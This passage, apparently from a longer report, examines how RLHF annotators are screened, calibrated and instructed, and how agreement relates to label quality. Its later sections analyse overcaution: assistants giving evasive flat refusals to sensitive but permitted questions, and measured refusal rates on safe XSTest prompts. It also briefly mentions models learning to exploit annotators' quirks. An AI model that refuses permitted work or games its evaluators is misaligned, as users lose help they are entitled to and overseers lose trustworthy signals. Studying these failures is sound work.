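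When the researchers later labeled about 320 comparisons themselves, they agreed with the annotators only about 63% of the time. They called this poor compared with similar projects, though they suspected that the sample was unusually difficult. Anthropic's largest reward model, trained on the annotators' choices, matched the researchers' choices slightly more often than the annotators did, possibly because training averages out individual mistakes. Training doesn't remove mistakes that most annotators make, such as trusting a web link without opening it.

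### Onboarding and practice

People who passed OpenAI's screening still had to learn how its researchers made trade-offs. In the summarisation project, new annotators first completed paid training on a shared set of comparisons. For some comparisons, the website immediately showed which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Stiennon and colleagues kept the annotators who met minimum standards for speed and agreement.

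Annotators learned from this practice how to weigh the qualities of a good summary against one another. The guidelines listed six, roughly in order of importance, starting with capturing the essence of the post, then clarity and accuracy, but gave no firm rules for weighing them. They said annotators would "pick up" this skill through practice and feedback.

Suppose someone nervous about a first date at the beach asks Reddit for tips. One summary describes the date and the nerves elegantly but leaves out the request, while another includes it but is clumsy. Essence ranks above clarity, but an annotator may not know whether the request is part of the essence. Seeing which summary the researchers chose and why would give the annotator a rule for this post and many like it, but anyone who later read only the guidelines would not find that rule.

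Stiennon and colleagues also had annotators write down what they thought each summary meant before seeing the original post. Someone who has read the post can fill in missing information without noticing, so this step revealed ambiguities that annotators might otherwise have overlooked. It also made it harder to judge summaries only by looking for copied sentences.

In *Eye of Judgement* (2025), a more recent evaluation of language models that respond in Russian, researchers checked annotators in a similar way, although these annotators scored responses on separate criteria instead of comparing pairs. After training, the researchers compared each annotator's scores with reference answers to decide who was ready for the main stage. When a score did not match, a supervisor who knew the subject read the annotator's comments to determine how serious the discrepancy was. The researchers selected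 only the good annotators, which left two for each judgement. Reading comments takes longer than counting matches, but it can distinguish an annotator who missed an error from one who had a reasonable argument for a different score.

### Checks during the work

Most comparisons in the summarisation project had only one annotator, so Stiennon and colleagues drew about 10–20% of each annotator's questions from a shared pool. They used the shared questions to look for weak performance and to show annotators where they disagreed with others.

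The researchers occasionally labeled comparisons too. Annotators had rated their confidence in each choice on a nine-point scale, but the same rating could mean different things to different people. For each annotator, the researchers calculated the confidence level above which they could expect the annotator's choices to match their own 80% of the time. They used only labels above that level when comparing reward models to pick the best one.

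Annotators can also change their standards over time. To detect this, Stiennon and colleagues included comparisons between a summary from an early model and one written by a person in most batches. Neither source changed during the project, so a change in how often annotators favoured one would probably have meant that their standards had shifted. That rate stayed roughly constant. Ziegler and colleagues had seen more drift in an early version of their project, in which annotators scored each response from 1 to 10. As the model changed, annotators adjusted their scores to what they had become used to seeing.

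OpenAI's researchers also answered questions in a shared chat room, held office hours and occasionally discussed disagreements with annotators on video calls. An accident in the 2019 project shows why annotators need a way to reach the researchers. Ziegler and colleagues were training a model to write cheerful text and had told annotators to treat sexually explicit content as strongly negative. A programming error then reversed the reward, so the model learned to write only explicit text. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. They suggested letting every annotator stop training, just as Toyota's factory workers can pull a cord to halt a production line.

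### Removing annotators and labels

Stiennon and colleagues kept good annotators throughout the project and fired those who performed worst. But when they removed the labels of annotators with low agreement from the training data, the reward model did not improve. Removing low-confidence labels made the model worse, even though those labels were less useful than confident ones.

An annotator who agrees with the researchers 65% of the time still gives the reward model some information, and training the model can average out part of the noise. So it can make sense to replace a weak annotator but keep the labels already paid for, since new labels will cost money whoever makes them. The exception is an annotator who consistently applies the wrong rule, because more labels from that person would reinforce the mistake.

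Asking several people to judge the same pair also reduces noise. When Stiennon and colleagues took the most common choice of three annotators, agreement with researchers rose from 72% to 77%. If annotators had made independent mistakes at the same rate on every pair, it would have risen to about 81%. Some pairs were probably too close in quality to judge reliably, and on others the annotators may have agreed with each other but not with the researchers.

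### Why did unscreened annotators agree more?

InstructGPT's screened annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, compared with 77.3% for a second group who had not taken the screening test. Ouyang and colleagues hired the second group from the same vendors. This group produced no training data, so the researchers could use it to check whether the models appealed to people other than those who had trained them. If screening selects people who understand the task in the same way, the screened group should have agreed more often.

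Chance alone is unlikely to explain the 4.7-point gap. The stated margins are 1.3 and 1.5 points, and even on the most cautious reading of them, the gap is more than twice its standard error. The margins may still understate the uncertainty if a few people supplied most of the labels.

The second group may have had easier comparisons. It is easier to choose between a good response and a bad one than between two similar responses from the same model. If annotators agreed on 65% of hard pairs and 85% of easy pairs, about the range that Stiennon and colleagues found between annotators and researchers, a set with 38% easy pairs would give 72.6% agreement and one with 62% would give about 77.3%. A different mix of comparisons could therefore account for the whole gap.

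If the 72.6% comes from training labels, the two groups also followed different instructions. OpenAI reversed its order of priorities for the final evaluations, and the second group took part only in evaluations.

The screening may instead have worked as intended. It selected people who were alert to sensitive content and was designed to build a team with knowledge of many cultural groups. Someone who recognises an obscure insult will mark down a response that a colleague considers harmless, so a more perceptive team could disagree more often. Unscreened annotators might also agree more often because they rely on the same shortcuts, such as always choosing the longer response, whether or not it is better.

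Ouyang and colleagues do not say whether both groups judged the same pairs under the same instructions, so the two rates cannot show which of these explanations is correct. They also do not report how often the unscreened annotators agreed with researchers, which would help to distinguish good judgement from a shared shortcut. The results show that annotators can reach high agreement without passing this screening test, but not that the test lowered agreement. To find out whether it did, a developer would have to give both groups the same comparisons and instructions.

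### Selecting people who agree with the researchers

Developers often choose annotators by how well they agree with researchers, then cite high agreement as evidence that the labels are good, which is circular. Suppose a screening test has 40 pairs of responses. In 30 pairs, one response is clearly better and everyone chooses it. In the other 10, the responses differ only in tone, and the researchers always prefer the formal one. Half the candidates do too, and the other half always prefer the friendly one.

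Candidates who like formality score 100% and the others score 75%. The pass mark is 80%, so the developer hires only the first group. Two candidates picked at random before the test would have agreed on 87.5% of the pairs on average, but any two hires agree on all of them. Selection alone has raised agreement, without anyone learning anything, and there is still no evidence that users prefer a formal tone.

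Practice with feedback can have the same effect. An annotator who learns that the researchers chose the more formal response will choose the more formal one next time, whether the researchers had a good reason or just a habit. In the summarisation project, researchers who had discussed comparisons with each other agreed about 95% of the time, compared with their usual 73%. Discussion can correct oversights, but it can also lead a group to settle on an arbitrary convention.

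This matters less when annotators stand in for the developer. Stiennon and colleagues defined a good summary by their own judgement and hired annotators because they could not make every comparison themselves. High agreement then showed that the annotators were doing what the researchers wanted, but it would be much weaker evidence that Reddit users would like the summaries.

To find out whether the researchers are right, a developer needs evidence from outside the group it selected. It can check factual claims against reliable sources, or ask the people who wrote the prompts which response they prefer. InstructGPT's unscreened annotators provided a partial check. They preferred its responses to GPT-3's about as often as the screened group did, so the improvement did not depend on the screened group's tastes. But both groups came from the same vendors, and OpenAI's customers might have judged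 differently. In 2019 Ziegler and colleagues warned against evaluating a model with the same pool of people who had trained it, because it may have learned to exploit their quirks. They published samples of their model's output so that readers could judge for themselves.

### Calibration in a vendor contract

Many developers buy comparisons from a vendor, which puts another company between the researchers and the annotators. Lambert describes a possible contract in which the buyer and vendor first agree on detailed instructions. The vendor then delivers data in weekly batches, typically for about six weeks, with larger batches towards the end.

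The first weeks are mainly for calibration. The buyer inspects the labels, tries them in training and tells the vendor what to change. Much of the early data is discarded because it can contain a misunderstanding shared by the whole workforce, or follow a rule that the buyer has since changed, and collecting more labels with the same error would not cancel it out. Stiennon and colleagues found that it was better to keep weak labels, but theirs were mostly noisy.

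The data should be visibly improving the model by the fourth or fifth week. If it isn't, the buyer may find it hard to stop, because vendors schedule their workforces weeks or months ahead. Comparisons are most useful when the responses come from a recent version of the model in training, so a team that is new to RLHF may have to keep paying for comparisons of responses from models it doesn't trust. More experienced developers repeat the process many times; Meta, for example, collected the data for Llama 2 in 14 stages.

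Since then, developers have published little about how they select and train annotators. Chalkidis reviewed the documentation for six model families from five companies and found that most of the detail came from the early work on InstructGPT, Anthropic's assistant and Llama 2. OpenAI gave no further information about hiring or training annotators in its reports on GPT-4 and later models. For Claude 3, released in 2024, Anthropic said only that it used several data work platforms, which were responsible for engaging and managing the workers.

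## Whether detailed guidelines make annotators agree

The usual evidence that detailed guidelines help is a comparison between companies. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with its lightly instructed annotators on about 63% of comparisons. OpenAI, which wrote fuller instructions and supervised annotators more closely, reported agreement rates above 70% for both text summaries and InstructGPT. But the projects also differed in many other ways, some of which could explain the whole gap.

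### What else differed between the companies

Anthropic's 63% is the rate of agreement between researchers and annotators, while InstructGPT's 72.6% is the rate among annotators. Anthropic's annotators had written the requests themselves and knew what they wanted, whereas the researchers only read the conversations later. When they disagreed, the researcher may have been the one who misjudged.

OpenAI chose annotators partly because they agreed with its researchers. Coyne takes this as a sign that OpenAI wanted annotators to reproduce the researchers' preferences. Anthropic did not choose annotators for agreement, so selection may explain part of the gap in agreement between the two companies.

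Anthropic's comparisons may also have been harder. OpenAI's annotators judged summaries of Reddit posts or responses to customers' prompts, while Anthropic's judged replies in open-ended conversations. In some of these conversations, the annotators tried to provoke harmful behaviour and chose the worse reply. The researchers sampled roughly 320 comparisons from data in which about 31% came from such conversations, so a random sample would have included about 100 of these comparisons.

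For about 54,000 of the 140,000 comparisons in that data, the model typically wrote 16 replies and a reward model picked the best to show. Two good replies are harder to tell apart than a good one and a bad one. Bai and colleagues found that their reward models were less accurate when both replies scored highly, although the models had also been trained on fewer such pairs.

The sample may have been harder than the full test set, since the reward model was several points less accurate on it. If people found it equally hard, their agreement on the full set would have been a few points above 63%. Sampling error adds uncertainty of about 5 points in either direction.

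The treatment of ties can affect agreement rates more than any of this. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had pairs of annotators choose response A, response B or neither. The two annotators gave the same answer 59% of the time, or 81% if "neither" counts as compatible with any answer. Anthropic discarded the weakest preferences from its data, while OpenAI let annotators mark ties, so their published agreement rates may not cover the same kinds of judgement.

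Agreement can also vary widely under a single set of guidelines. In OpenAI's summarisation project, agreement differed by 20 points between the weakest annotators on the hardest comparisons and the strongest on the easiest, about twice the gap between the companies.

### Changing only the guidelines

To isolate the effect of guidelines, researchers have to give similar people different instructions for judging the same items. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues did this for hate speech in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021). They randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20, and every group labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

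| Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Fleiss' kappa extends Cohen's kappa to more than two people. It is low in the first two groups because one label was much more common than the other. The figures imply that the more common label made up about 80% of the labels in each group, so people labeling at random in those proportions would have agreed on about two-thirds of the posts.

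The second and third groups answered the same question, so the 21-point difference between them almost certainly comes from the guidelines. The short definition had no measurable benefit. Those who received it also tended to disagree about the same posts as annotators who gave their personal view, which suggests they relied on their own opinions. A developer who adds one sentence defining "helpful" to otherwise minimal instructions might see just as little change.

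This experiment is the clearest evidence that detailed guidelines can raise agreement, but its annotators were classifying single posts into one of two categories. People comparing responses have to weigh several qualities, and the more accurate response may be less complete. Guidelines can define what counts as hateful, but it is harder to specify how much accuracy to give up for a more complete answer. Röttger and colleagues also tested only one set of detailed guidelines, so their results do not show which parts helped.

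They call the first group's task descriptive, because it surveys what annotators believe, and the third group's prescriptive, because it asks annotators to apply one belief set out in the guidelines. Disagreement in prescriptive work shows that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines have a gap. In descriptive work, it may be what the researcher wants to measure, and a low kappa doesn't measure how good the annotators are.

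Röttger and colleagues favour neither approach in general, but warn that data collected without choosing one neither captures the range of people's beliefs nor applies one belief consistently. Data collected with minimal instructions often has this problem. The question of which response annotators personally find more useful is descriptive, but a standard reward model treats their answers as evidence about a single reward that everyone shares. A proper survey would also need dozens or even hundreds of answers per item. Röttger and colleagues cite a project that collected toxicity ratings from 641 people but covered only 15 examples. By contrast, most InstructGPT comparisons had one annotator.

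### Changing the format

Dsouza and Kovatchev varied the format of the task and kept the instructions generic. They took 720 pairs of responses from Anthropic's data, half from conversations about helpfulness and half from conversations about harmlessness, and recruited 33 students from a graduate computer science course. After an hour of training, the students judged the "quality" of responses, which the researchers deliberately left undefined. Each student scored responses one at a time from 1 to 5 and, on another occasion, compared the same responses in pairs. Two students judged each pair.

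| Measure of agreement between two students | Separate scores | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Same preference, with "neither" as a third option | 54% | 59% |
| Same preference, or at least one chose "neither" | 86% | 81% |
| Weighted kappa for the preference | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Weighted kappa for the score or strength of preference | 0.48 | 0.43 |

Neither scoring responses nor comparing them had a clear advantage, although developers often assume that people find comparing easier. When the researchers converted each student's scores into preferences, the results matched that student's direct choices only 60% of the time, or 88% if "neither" counted as compatible. On the stricter measure, students agreed with themselves about as often as they agreed with each other.

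If some pairs were simply ambiguous, students should have disagreed about them in both formats, but the correlation between disagreement in the two formats was only 0.2. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that disagreement depends more on the design of the task than on the individual examples. That may be too strong, because each pair received only two judgements in each format. A lapse of attention can make a clear pair look ambiguous, and two students can agree on an ambiguous pair by luck. Both would weaken the correlation.

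Filtering can also raise kappa without better instructions. When the researchers removed the 13% of pairs on which students' direct comparisons were furthest apart, kappa for the strength of preference rose from 0.43 to 0.72. The same kind of filtering contributed to HelpSteer3-Preference's kappa of 0.89. Researchers can also change the task by asking about each quality separately. Annotators for Safe RLHF, a 2023 project, agreed more often when they judged helpfulness and harmlessness this way.

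### The missing experiment

The obvious next step would be to repeat the hate-speech experiment with response comparisons, giving one group minimal instructions and another detailed guidelines for judging the same pairs. A limited search of research from 2025 and 2026 found no such experiment. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that changing only the wording of the question shifted people's preferences in the intended direction, but its participants compared sequences of actions, not written responses.

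The closest experiment with written responses compared different checklists. For *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 1,147 difficult pairs of responses, many chosen because the worse response was longer, better formatted or more confident. For each prompt, experts wrote a short list of yes/no questions, usually four to six, without seeing the responses. Two experienced annotators judged 100 of the pairs, once with these checklists and once with ones written by Google's Gemini model. They picked the better response 92% of the time with the human checklists and 61% with Gemini's, where guessing would give 50%.

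Both checklists were detailed, so the difference reflects their content. The researchers do not report how the annotators would have done without a checklist, or how often they agreed with each other. Each checklist also applied to a single prompt, whereas a company's guidelines have to cover requests that nobody has seen yet.

### What annotators disagree about

Guidelines can only reduce some kinds of disagreement. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for the causes of disagreement in two datasets that had several judgements per pair. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs directly. In HelpSteer2, an earlier NVIDIA dataset with about 12,000 pairs, three to five annotators scored each response from 1 to 5, and the researchers inferred preferences from the difference between the scores. Agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.268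 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. After setting aside cases where annotators had only slight preferences or saw a tie, the researchers found opposing preferences in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

These figures cannot show that one dataset had better guidelines, because the prompts, responses and formats all differed. The list of causes of disagreement is more useful. The researchers compiled it by reading samples of disputed pairs. One disagreement can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%. The last column suggests what a rule could do about each cause, but the researchers did not examine which causes guidelines could remove.

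| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | What a guideline could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% | Set a default length or a tie-breaker |
| Lists, headings and other formatting | 20% | 32% | Say when to reward them |
| Request with several valid readings | 20% | 22% | Say whether to reward a clarifying question |
| Taste, mainly in creative writing | 14% | 22% | Very little |
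| Technical level | 10% | 10% | Name an assumed reader |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% | Rank errors by seriousness and require checks |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% | State the company's policy |
| Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% | Describe a good refusal |
| Whether to comply or refuse | 5% | 4% | State which requests to refuse |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% | List its abilities |

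A rule about refusals could settle many disputes, because how an assistant should refuse is partly the developer's decision. Rules about length could settle even more, but with less justification. One MultiPref user asked whether a gold or silver necklace would make a better gift, and annotators disagreed about whether a 356-word answer was better than a 53-word one. If the guidelines said to prefer the shorter answer, the annotators would agree, but the rule wouldn't change which answer users prefer.

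For other pairs, a useful rule is hard to imagine. Another user wanted a recipe for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky", Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem. One response began with a "mumbling pot" and the other with a "kitchen-bramble". Guidelines could include a check that the recipe works, but not a rule for deciding which poem is funnier.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences and that few are mistakes. They attribute over 75% of disagreements to factors such as length, complexity and ambiguous requests, while errors in a response played a part in only 14% to 24%. These percentages are rough, because when three of the researchers independently labeled the causes in 50 new examples from each dataset, their kappa was just under 0.6. Even so, a developer who discards disputed pairs to remove mistakes would probably discard many differences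 in taste as well.

### Detailed criteria and borderline cases

Even experts with written criteria often disagree. In part of HealthBench, a test of how well AI models answer medical questions, physicians judged whether a response met a specific criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians and found disagreement in 22.5% of cases. The physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, so two people answering at random in that proportion would disagree about 35% of the time. For two physicians, the typical number per case, kappa (agreement corrected for chance) is therefore only about 0.36.

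Better-written criteria might not help much. Most of the variation in whether physicians disagreed came from the particular case, while the choice of criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9%. A few unreliable physicians didn't cause the disagreement either, since removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

Missing information was one cause of disagreement. When a conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, the odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high as when there was no uncertainty. Uncertainty in the medical evidence itself did not raise the odds. Giving annotators the patient's age or the purpose of the question may therefore help more than adding another page of instructions, but most of the disagreement would remain, because missing information explained only about 3% of the variation.

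Physicians mostly agreed about clearly good or bad responses and disagreed about borderline ones. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), native Korean speakers scored responses from 1 to 5. They had a rubric, an example answer that deserved full marks and 30 minutes of training, but two annotators gave the same score only 52.2% of the time. They agreed most often about the worst responses and least often about the best.

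Comparing agreement rates from different years is risky. If models improve and annotators more often have to choose between two good responses, agreement could fall even if the guidelines get better.

### Disagreeing with oneself

People sometimes answer differently when they see the same thing twice. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people's answers to political questions changed almost at random over time. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that annotators with no real opinion may be just as inconsistent, and that others form an opinion on the spot from whatever catches their attention. The same annotator might therefore call a response balanced one day and evasive a few days later.

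PRISM is a dataset in which people rated chatbot responses from 1 to 100. Researchers found 44 cases in it where the same person had rated an identical response to an identical prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. The average difference was 35 points. One annotator gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100.

The researchers judged that 25 of the 44 cases reflected no real preference and 14 reflected a preference formed on the spot. They attributed four to problems such as careless reading and one to a genuine opinion that had not yet settled. The often-quoted figure of 57% is the 25 cases as a share of these 44, which were selected for their inconsistency, so it does not apply to ratings in general. Across PRISM and a second dataset, PluriHarms, slightly more than 5% of annotators showed large inconsistencies.

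In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared each person's ratings within three pairs of prompts they considered equivalent. Of 281 pairs of ratings, 70.8% were close, 12.5% were moderately far apart and 16.7% differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to raise a reactor's power by manipulating boron while suppressing automatic shutdown.

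Three pairs of prompts are not many, and an annotator could reasonably see differences between two requests that the researchers consider equivalent. All the annotators were also giving scores, which can change without changing which response they prefer. Someone who scores two responses 87 and 70 one day and 54 and 40 the next still prefers the first.

Less consistent annotators also rated prompts as less harmful, by about 13 points on average. Demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so screening annotators for these traits would not remove it. People who failed attention checks had already been excluded.

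Asking an annotator the same question twice cannot reveal whether annotators interpret it differently, because someone who always reads "helpful" the same way will look consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that if annotators differ for this reason, the developer should improve the question. Defining "helpful" may not be enough, because it involves trade-offs that people weigh according to their values. Two annotators can agree that a helpful response is accurate, complete and kind, and still choose differently when the accurate response is less kind. Guidelines would need to specify which quality takes priority, as InstructGPT's did.

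*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) directly tested the consistency of comparisons. In the study, 87 people compared answers to questions they had put to ChatGPT themselves. One answer drew on a stored profile of the person and the other did not. The instructions asked for an overall preference and did not say whether a more personal answer was better. Three days later, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices.

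The ten annotators favoured the same response as they had originally 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first considered one response much better and 59% when they had considered it slightly better. The scale also allowed "about the same", so some of the changes may have been from a slight preference to a tie. With only ten people, the 68% could easily be off by 10 points, and the gap between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. The researchers still considered slight preferences too unstable to use when testing their reward model.

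This result helps in interpreting the rates from Anthropic and OpenAI. Someone who picks their usual favourite 80% of the time will make the same choice twice 68% of the time, and two such people with identical tastes will agree no more often than that. If annotators in 2022 were similar, their agreement rate could be in the 60s or low 70s even if they all valued the same things.

Guidelines might reduce wavering too, by giving an annotator the same rule to apply each time. In the hate-speech experiment, annotators with detailed guidelines agreed with each other 93.7% of the time. They could not have agreed that often if each had wavered as much as the ten participants did. It is unknown whether guidelines can reduce wavering as much when annotators compare responses.

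### When annotators agree on the wrong answer

Agreement measures reliability, which is whether different people, or the same person at different times, give the same answer. Validity is whether the answer captures what the developer wants to know. A rule can increase reliability while reducing validity.

Suppose a developer wants to know which response users would prefer. Users prefer the longer response in 55 of 100 pairs, and the guidelines tell annotators to choose the longer one. Any two annotators will agree on nearly every pair, but each annotator's labels will match users' preferences on only about 55 pairs. A reward model trained on these labels will learn to give longer responses higher scores.

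Now suppose the developer drops the rule and hires three careful people who each identify the users' choice 80% of the time, with independent mistakes. Any two of them agree on only 68% of response pairs, but the majority verdict matches the users' choice about 90% of the time. A developer who judged the projects by agreement would keep the rule about length, even though dropping it produced better data.

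Low agreement still limits quality. If every pair has one right answer, exactly one of two annotators is right whenever they disagree. With an agreement rate of a, their average accuracy cannot exceed (1 + a)/2. At 63% agreement, the limit is 81.5%. High agreement raises this limit but does not guarantee any minimum accuracy, because two people can agree on every pair and be wrong each time.

Real guidelines are rarely as crude as a rule about length, but a criterion that looks sensible can have the same effect. In one example from *RubricBench*, a user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years without giving an interest rate. The experts' checklist gives credit for asking for the rate, while the AI-written one gives credit for correct arithmetic. Two annotators who followed the AI-written checklist would therefore both prefer the response that invented a rate of 3%.

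Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested the difference between reliability and validity by asking five AI raters to score text against written criteria. They found the criteria on which the raters disagreed most and had another model clarify them. For news summaries, agreement between the raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (another measure that corrects for chance), rose by 0.069 from 0.577. The raters' agreement with human experts did not detectably change. For medical conversations and casual dialogue, the clearer criteria produced no convincing improvement in either kind of agreement.

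In another test, the researchers clarified randomly chosen criteria instead of the disputed ones. This barely changed how much the raters agreed with each other on news summaries. Their combined scores were slightly closer to the experts' than when the researchers clarified the disputed criteria, though the difference could be due to chance. People may respond to clearer guidelines differently from AI raters, but a developer who revises guidelines only until annotators stop disagreeing runs the same risk.

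## How instructions about harm produced evasive assistants

Annotators can follow a simple instruction correctly and still produce labels that train an assistant badly. The best-documented case is the harmlessness data that Anthropic collected in 2022. Early in the project, Bai and colleagues found that many of their models gave the same exaggerated replies to any remotely sensitive question. For example, if a user expressed the slightest displeasure, the assistant recommended therapy or professional help.

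Anthropic later called such replies evasive. An evasive reply, such as "I can't answer that," avoids harm by declining to engage, without explaining why or offering other help. Anthropic traced these replies partly to its instructions to annotators.

### The wording of the instruction

Annotators saw a pop-up titled "Make an AI Assistant Say Bad Things", with instructions to get the assistant to behave badly. At each turn, as instructed, they chose the more harmful of two replies. The conversation continued with the reply they chose, and the other reply became the preferred one in the training data.

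Bai and colleagues chose this wording so that annotators could trick and exploit the models as fully as possible, which suited the team's separate research on harmful behaviour. In an early version, annotators tried to provoke harm but picked the least harmful reply. This confused some of them and often led to errors in the data.

Later that year, Anthropic described the instruction differently. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wrote that they had simply asked workers to choose the more harmless response, which probably produced a lot of data favouring evasiveness. They added in a footnote that asking for the more *harmful* response may also have contributed. The early version might explain the discrepancy, but Anthropic does not report how many comparisons came from it.

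Asking annotators to pick the more harmful reply or the more harmless one should produce the same label for any single pair, because identifying one also identifies the other. But the conversation continues from the reply they pick, so an annotator who picks the more harmful reply continues a conversation that has already turned harmful, while one who picks the more harmless reply may continue from a refusal.

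### Why a flat refusal is hard to beat

Suppose an annotator asks how to read a partner's private messages in secret. The model might produce any of four replies:

- **Compliance:** instructions for installing spyware on the partner's phone.
- **Nonsense:** the word "messages", repeated several times.
- **Flat refusal:** "I can't answer that."
- **Explained refusal:** a reply which says that secretly reading someone's messages violates their privacy and may be illegal, and suggests how to talk to the partner instead.

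Annotators have to say which of two replies is more harmful. Only complying with the request does any harm, so this comparison gives them no reason to prefer a refusal with an explanation to one without, even though most people would rank the explained refusal first.

| Pair | More harmful reply | Result in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance and nonsense | Compliance | Nonsense preferred |
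| Compliance and flat refusal | Compliance | Flat refusal preferred |
| Compliance and explained refusal | Compliance | Explained refusal preferred |
| Nonsense and flat refusal | Neither | Dropped, or an arbitrary label |
| Nonsense and explained refusal | Neither | Dropped, or an arbitrary label |
| Flat refusal and explained refusal | Neither | Dropped, or an arbitrary label |

Anthropic discarded the weakest preferences, so an annotator who chose a middle button added nothing to the data. The three remaining pairs train the reward model to score compliance below the other three replies, but provide no information about how to order those three.

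If annotators identify compliance as the more harmful reply 95% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula scores each of the other three replies ln 19, or about 2.94, above it. Because those three score the same, the assistant gains nothing by explaining a refusal, and it may score lower. If compliance scores 0, and one in ten attempted explanations reveals a usable detail and scores 0 too, explained refusals will average 2.65. A flat refusal reveals nothing and always scores 2.94, so training will favour it.

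This would reverse if the explained refusal had a reward only 0.33 higher than the flat one, which corresponds to annotators choosing it 58% of the time. Under the instruction, annotators had no way to express even that mild preference.

Bai and colleagues similarly argued that refusing is easier to learn than helping, because a model only has to recognise a harmful request to reply "I can't answer that". If a refusal is already the least harmful reply possible, collecting more comparisons of the same kind won't improve on it. The researchers wanted a "hostage negotiator", their nickname for an assistant that would explain why a request was harmful and perhaps try to talk the user out of it.

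### Few good answers to learn from

The way the conversations continued made it even harder to train an assistant to respond skillfully to harmful requests. Once the annotator had picked the spyware instructions, both replies at the next turn continued a conversation in which the assistant had already helped. Conversations typically contained about four comparisons, so roughly three-quarters of the comparisons came after the first turn. Bai and colleagues concluded that, beyond the first turn, their models never learned what a sophisticated response to a harmful request might look like.

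The harmlessness data was also limited because it came almost entirely from an early model. About 42,000 harmlessness comparisons used replies from Anthropic's first assistant, before any RLHF, and only about 2,000 used replies from the system that generated several replies and showed the best ones. Anthropic later collected 22,000 helpfulness comparisons from RLHF models that it updated roughly every week, but no harmlessness comparisons. As a result, annotators rarely had two good answers to a harmful request to compare, even as the answers to ordinary requests improved.

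Training then raised the assistant's rewards on harmful prompts to the top of the range covered by the annotators' comparisons, while its rewards on ordinary requests stayed well inside that range. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness.

The researchers partly fixed the evasiveness by using a larger share of ordinary requests during reinforcement learning. By adjusting the balance, they could produce a model that avoided sensitive topics or one that almost always engaged with them. Their final assistant fell in between. When asked who the most beautiful person was, it said it had no opinion on subjective matters. When asked whether two men should be allowed to marry, it first disclaimed any opinion, then described US law and public attitudes. When asked whether people with mental illness are "crazy", it directly rejected the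 idea.

### What annotators had preferred

Anthropic released its comparisons as the Helpful and Harmless dataset, which developers have since used to train more than 200 models. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, examined a random tenth of the harmlessness data, about 4,200 conversations. They classified the reply that counted as preferred in each one:

| Category | Share | What the preferred reply did |
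|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 11.8% | Refused for safety reasons, or explained why the subject was harmful |
| Unhelpful | 44.5% | Produced nonsense, misunderstood, repeated the request or asked for more information |
| Harmful | 43.7% | Answered the harmful request or expressed a harmful opinion, but less badly than the alternative |

These figures complicate Anthropic's explanation. Flat and explained refusals together made up less than an eighth of the preferred replies, so the reward model was trained on fairly few comparisons that favored a deliberate refusal. Far more often, the preferred reply was confused or was the less harmful of two harmful replies. The model could still have learned that engaging with a harmful request was riskier than not engaging, but much of its evidence came from replies that failed by accident.

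A harmful reply can be correctly labeled as preferred if the alternative is worse. Helping with a prank does less harm than helping with a burglary, for example, and a reward model can learn from that difference. Training an assistant to imitate the preferred replies is riskier, because 88% of those replies were harmful or useless.

One weakness of the audit is that the researchers classified the conversations themselves, with only one judgement per conversation. They also counted requests for more information as unhelpful, although asking what someone means can be sensible when a message is ambiguous.

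Anthropic had not defined harm for its annotators, so their prompts varied. Some were about violent crimes, while one annotator asked what the assistant would write if it were eating alphabet soup. The dataset gives every comparison the same weight and does not record how serious the potential harm was.

### Training models on the data

Chehbouni and colleagues then trained three small, older language models, chosen because they had not already undergone extensive safety training. They trained one version of each model on only the helpfulness conversations, another on the full dataset, and a third on a filtered dataset that excluded any conversation whose prompt contained one of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young".

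The researchers tested each version on XSTest, a set of unsafe prompts and safe prompts that resemble them. They generated 25 responses to each prompt, and software counted a response as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry".

| Model | Training data | Safe prompts refused | Unsafe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2 Large | Full dataset | 33.7% | 61.2% |
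| GPT-2 Large | Filtered | 23.2% | 49.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Full dataset | 16.0% | 44.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Filtered | 17.2% | 39.3% |
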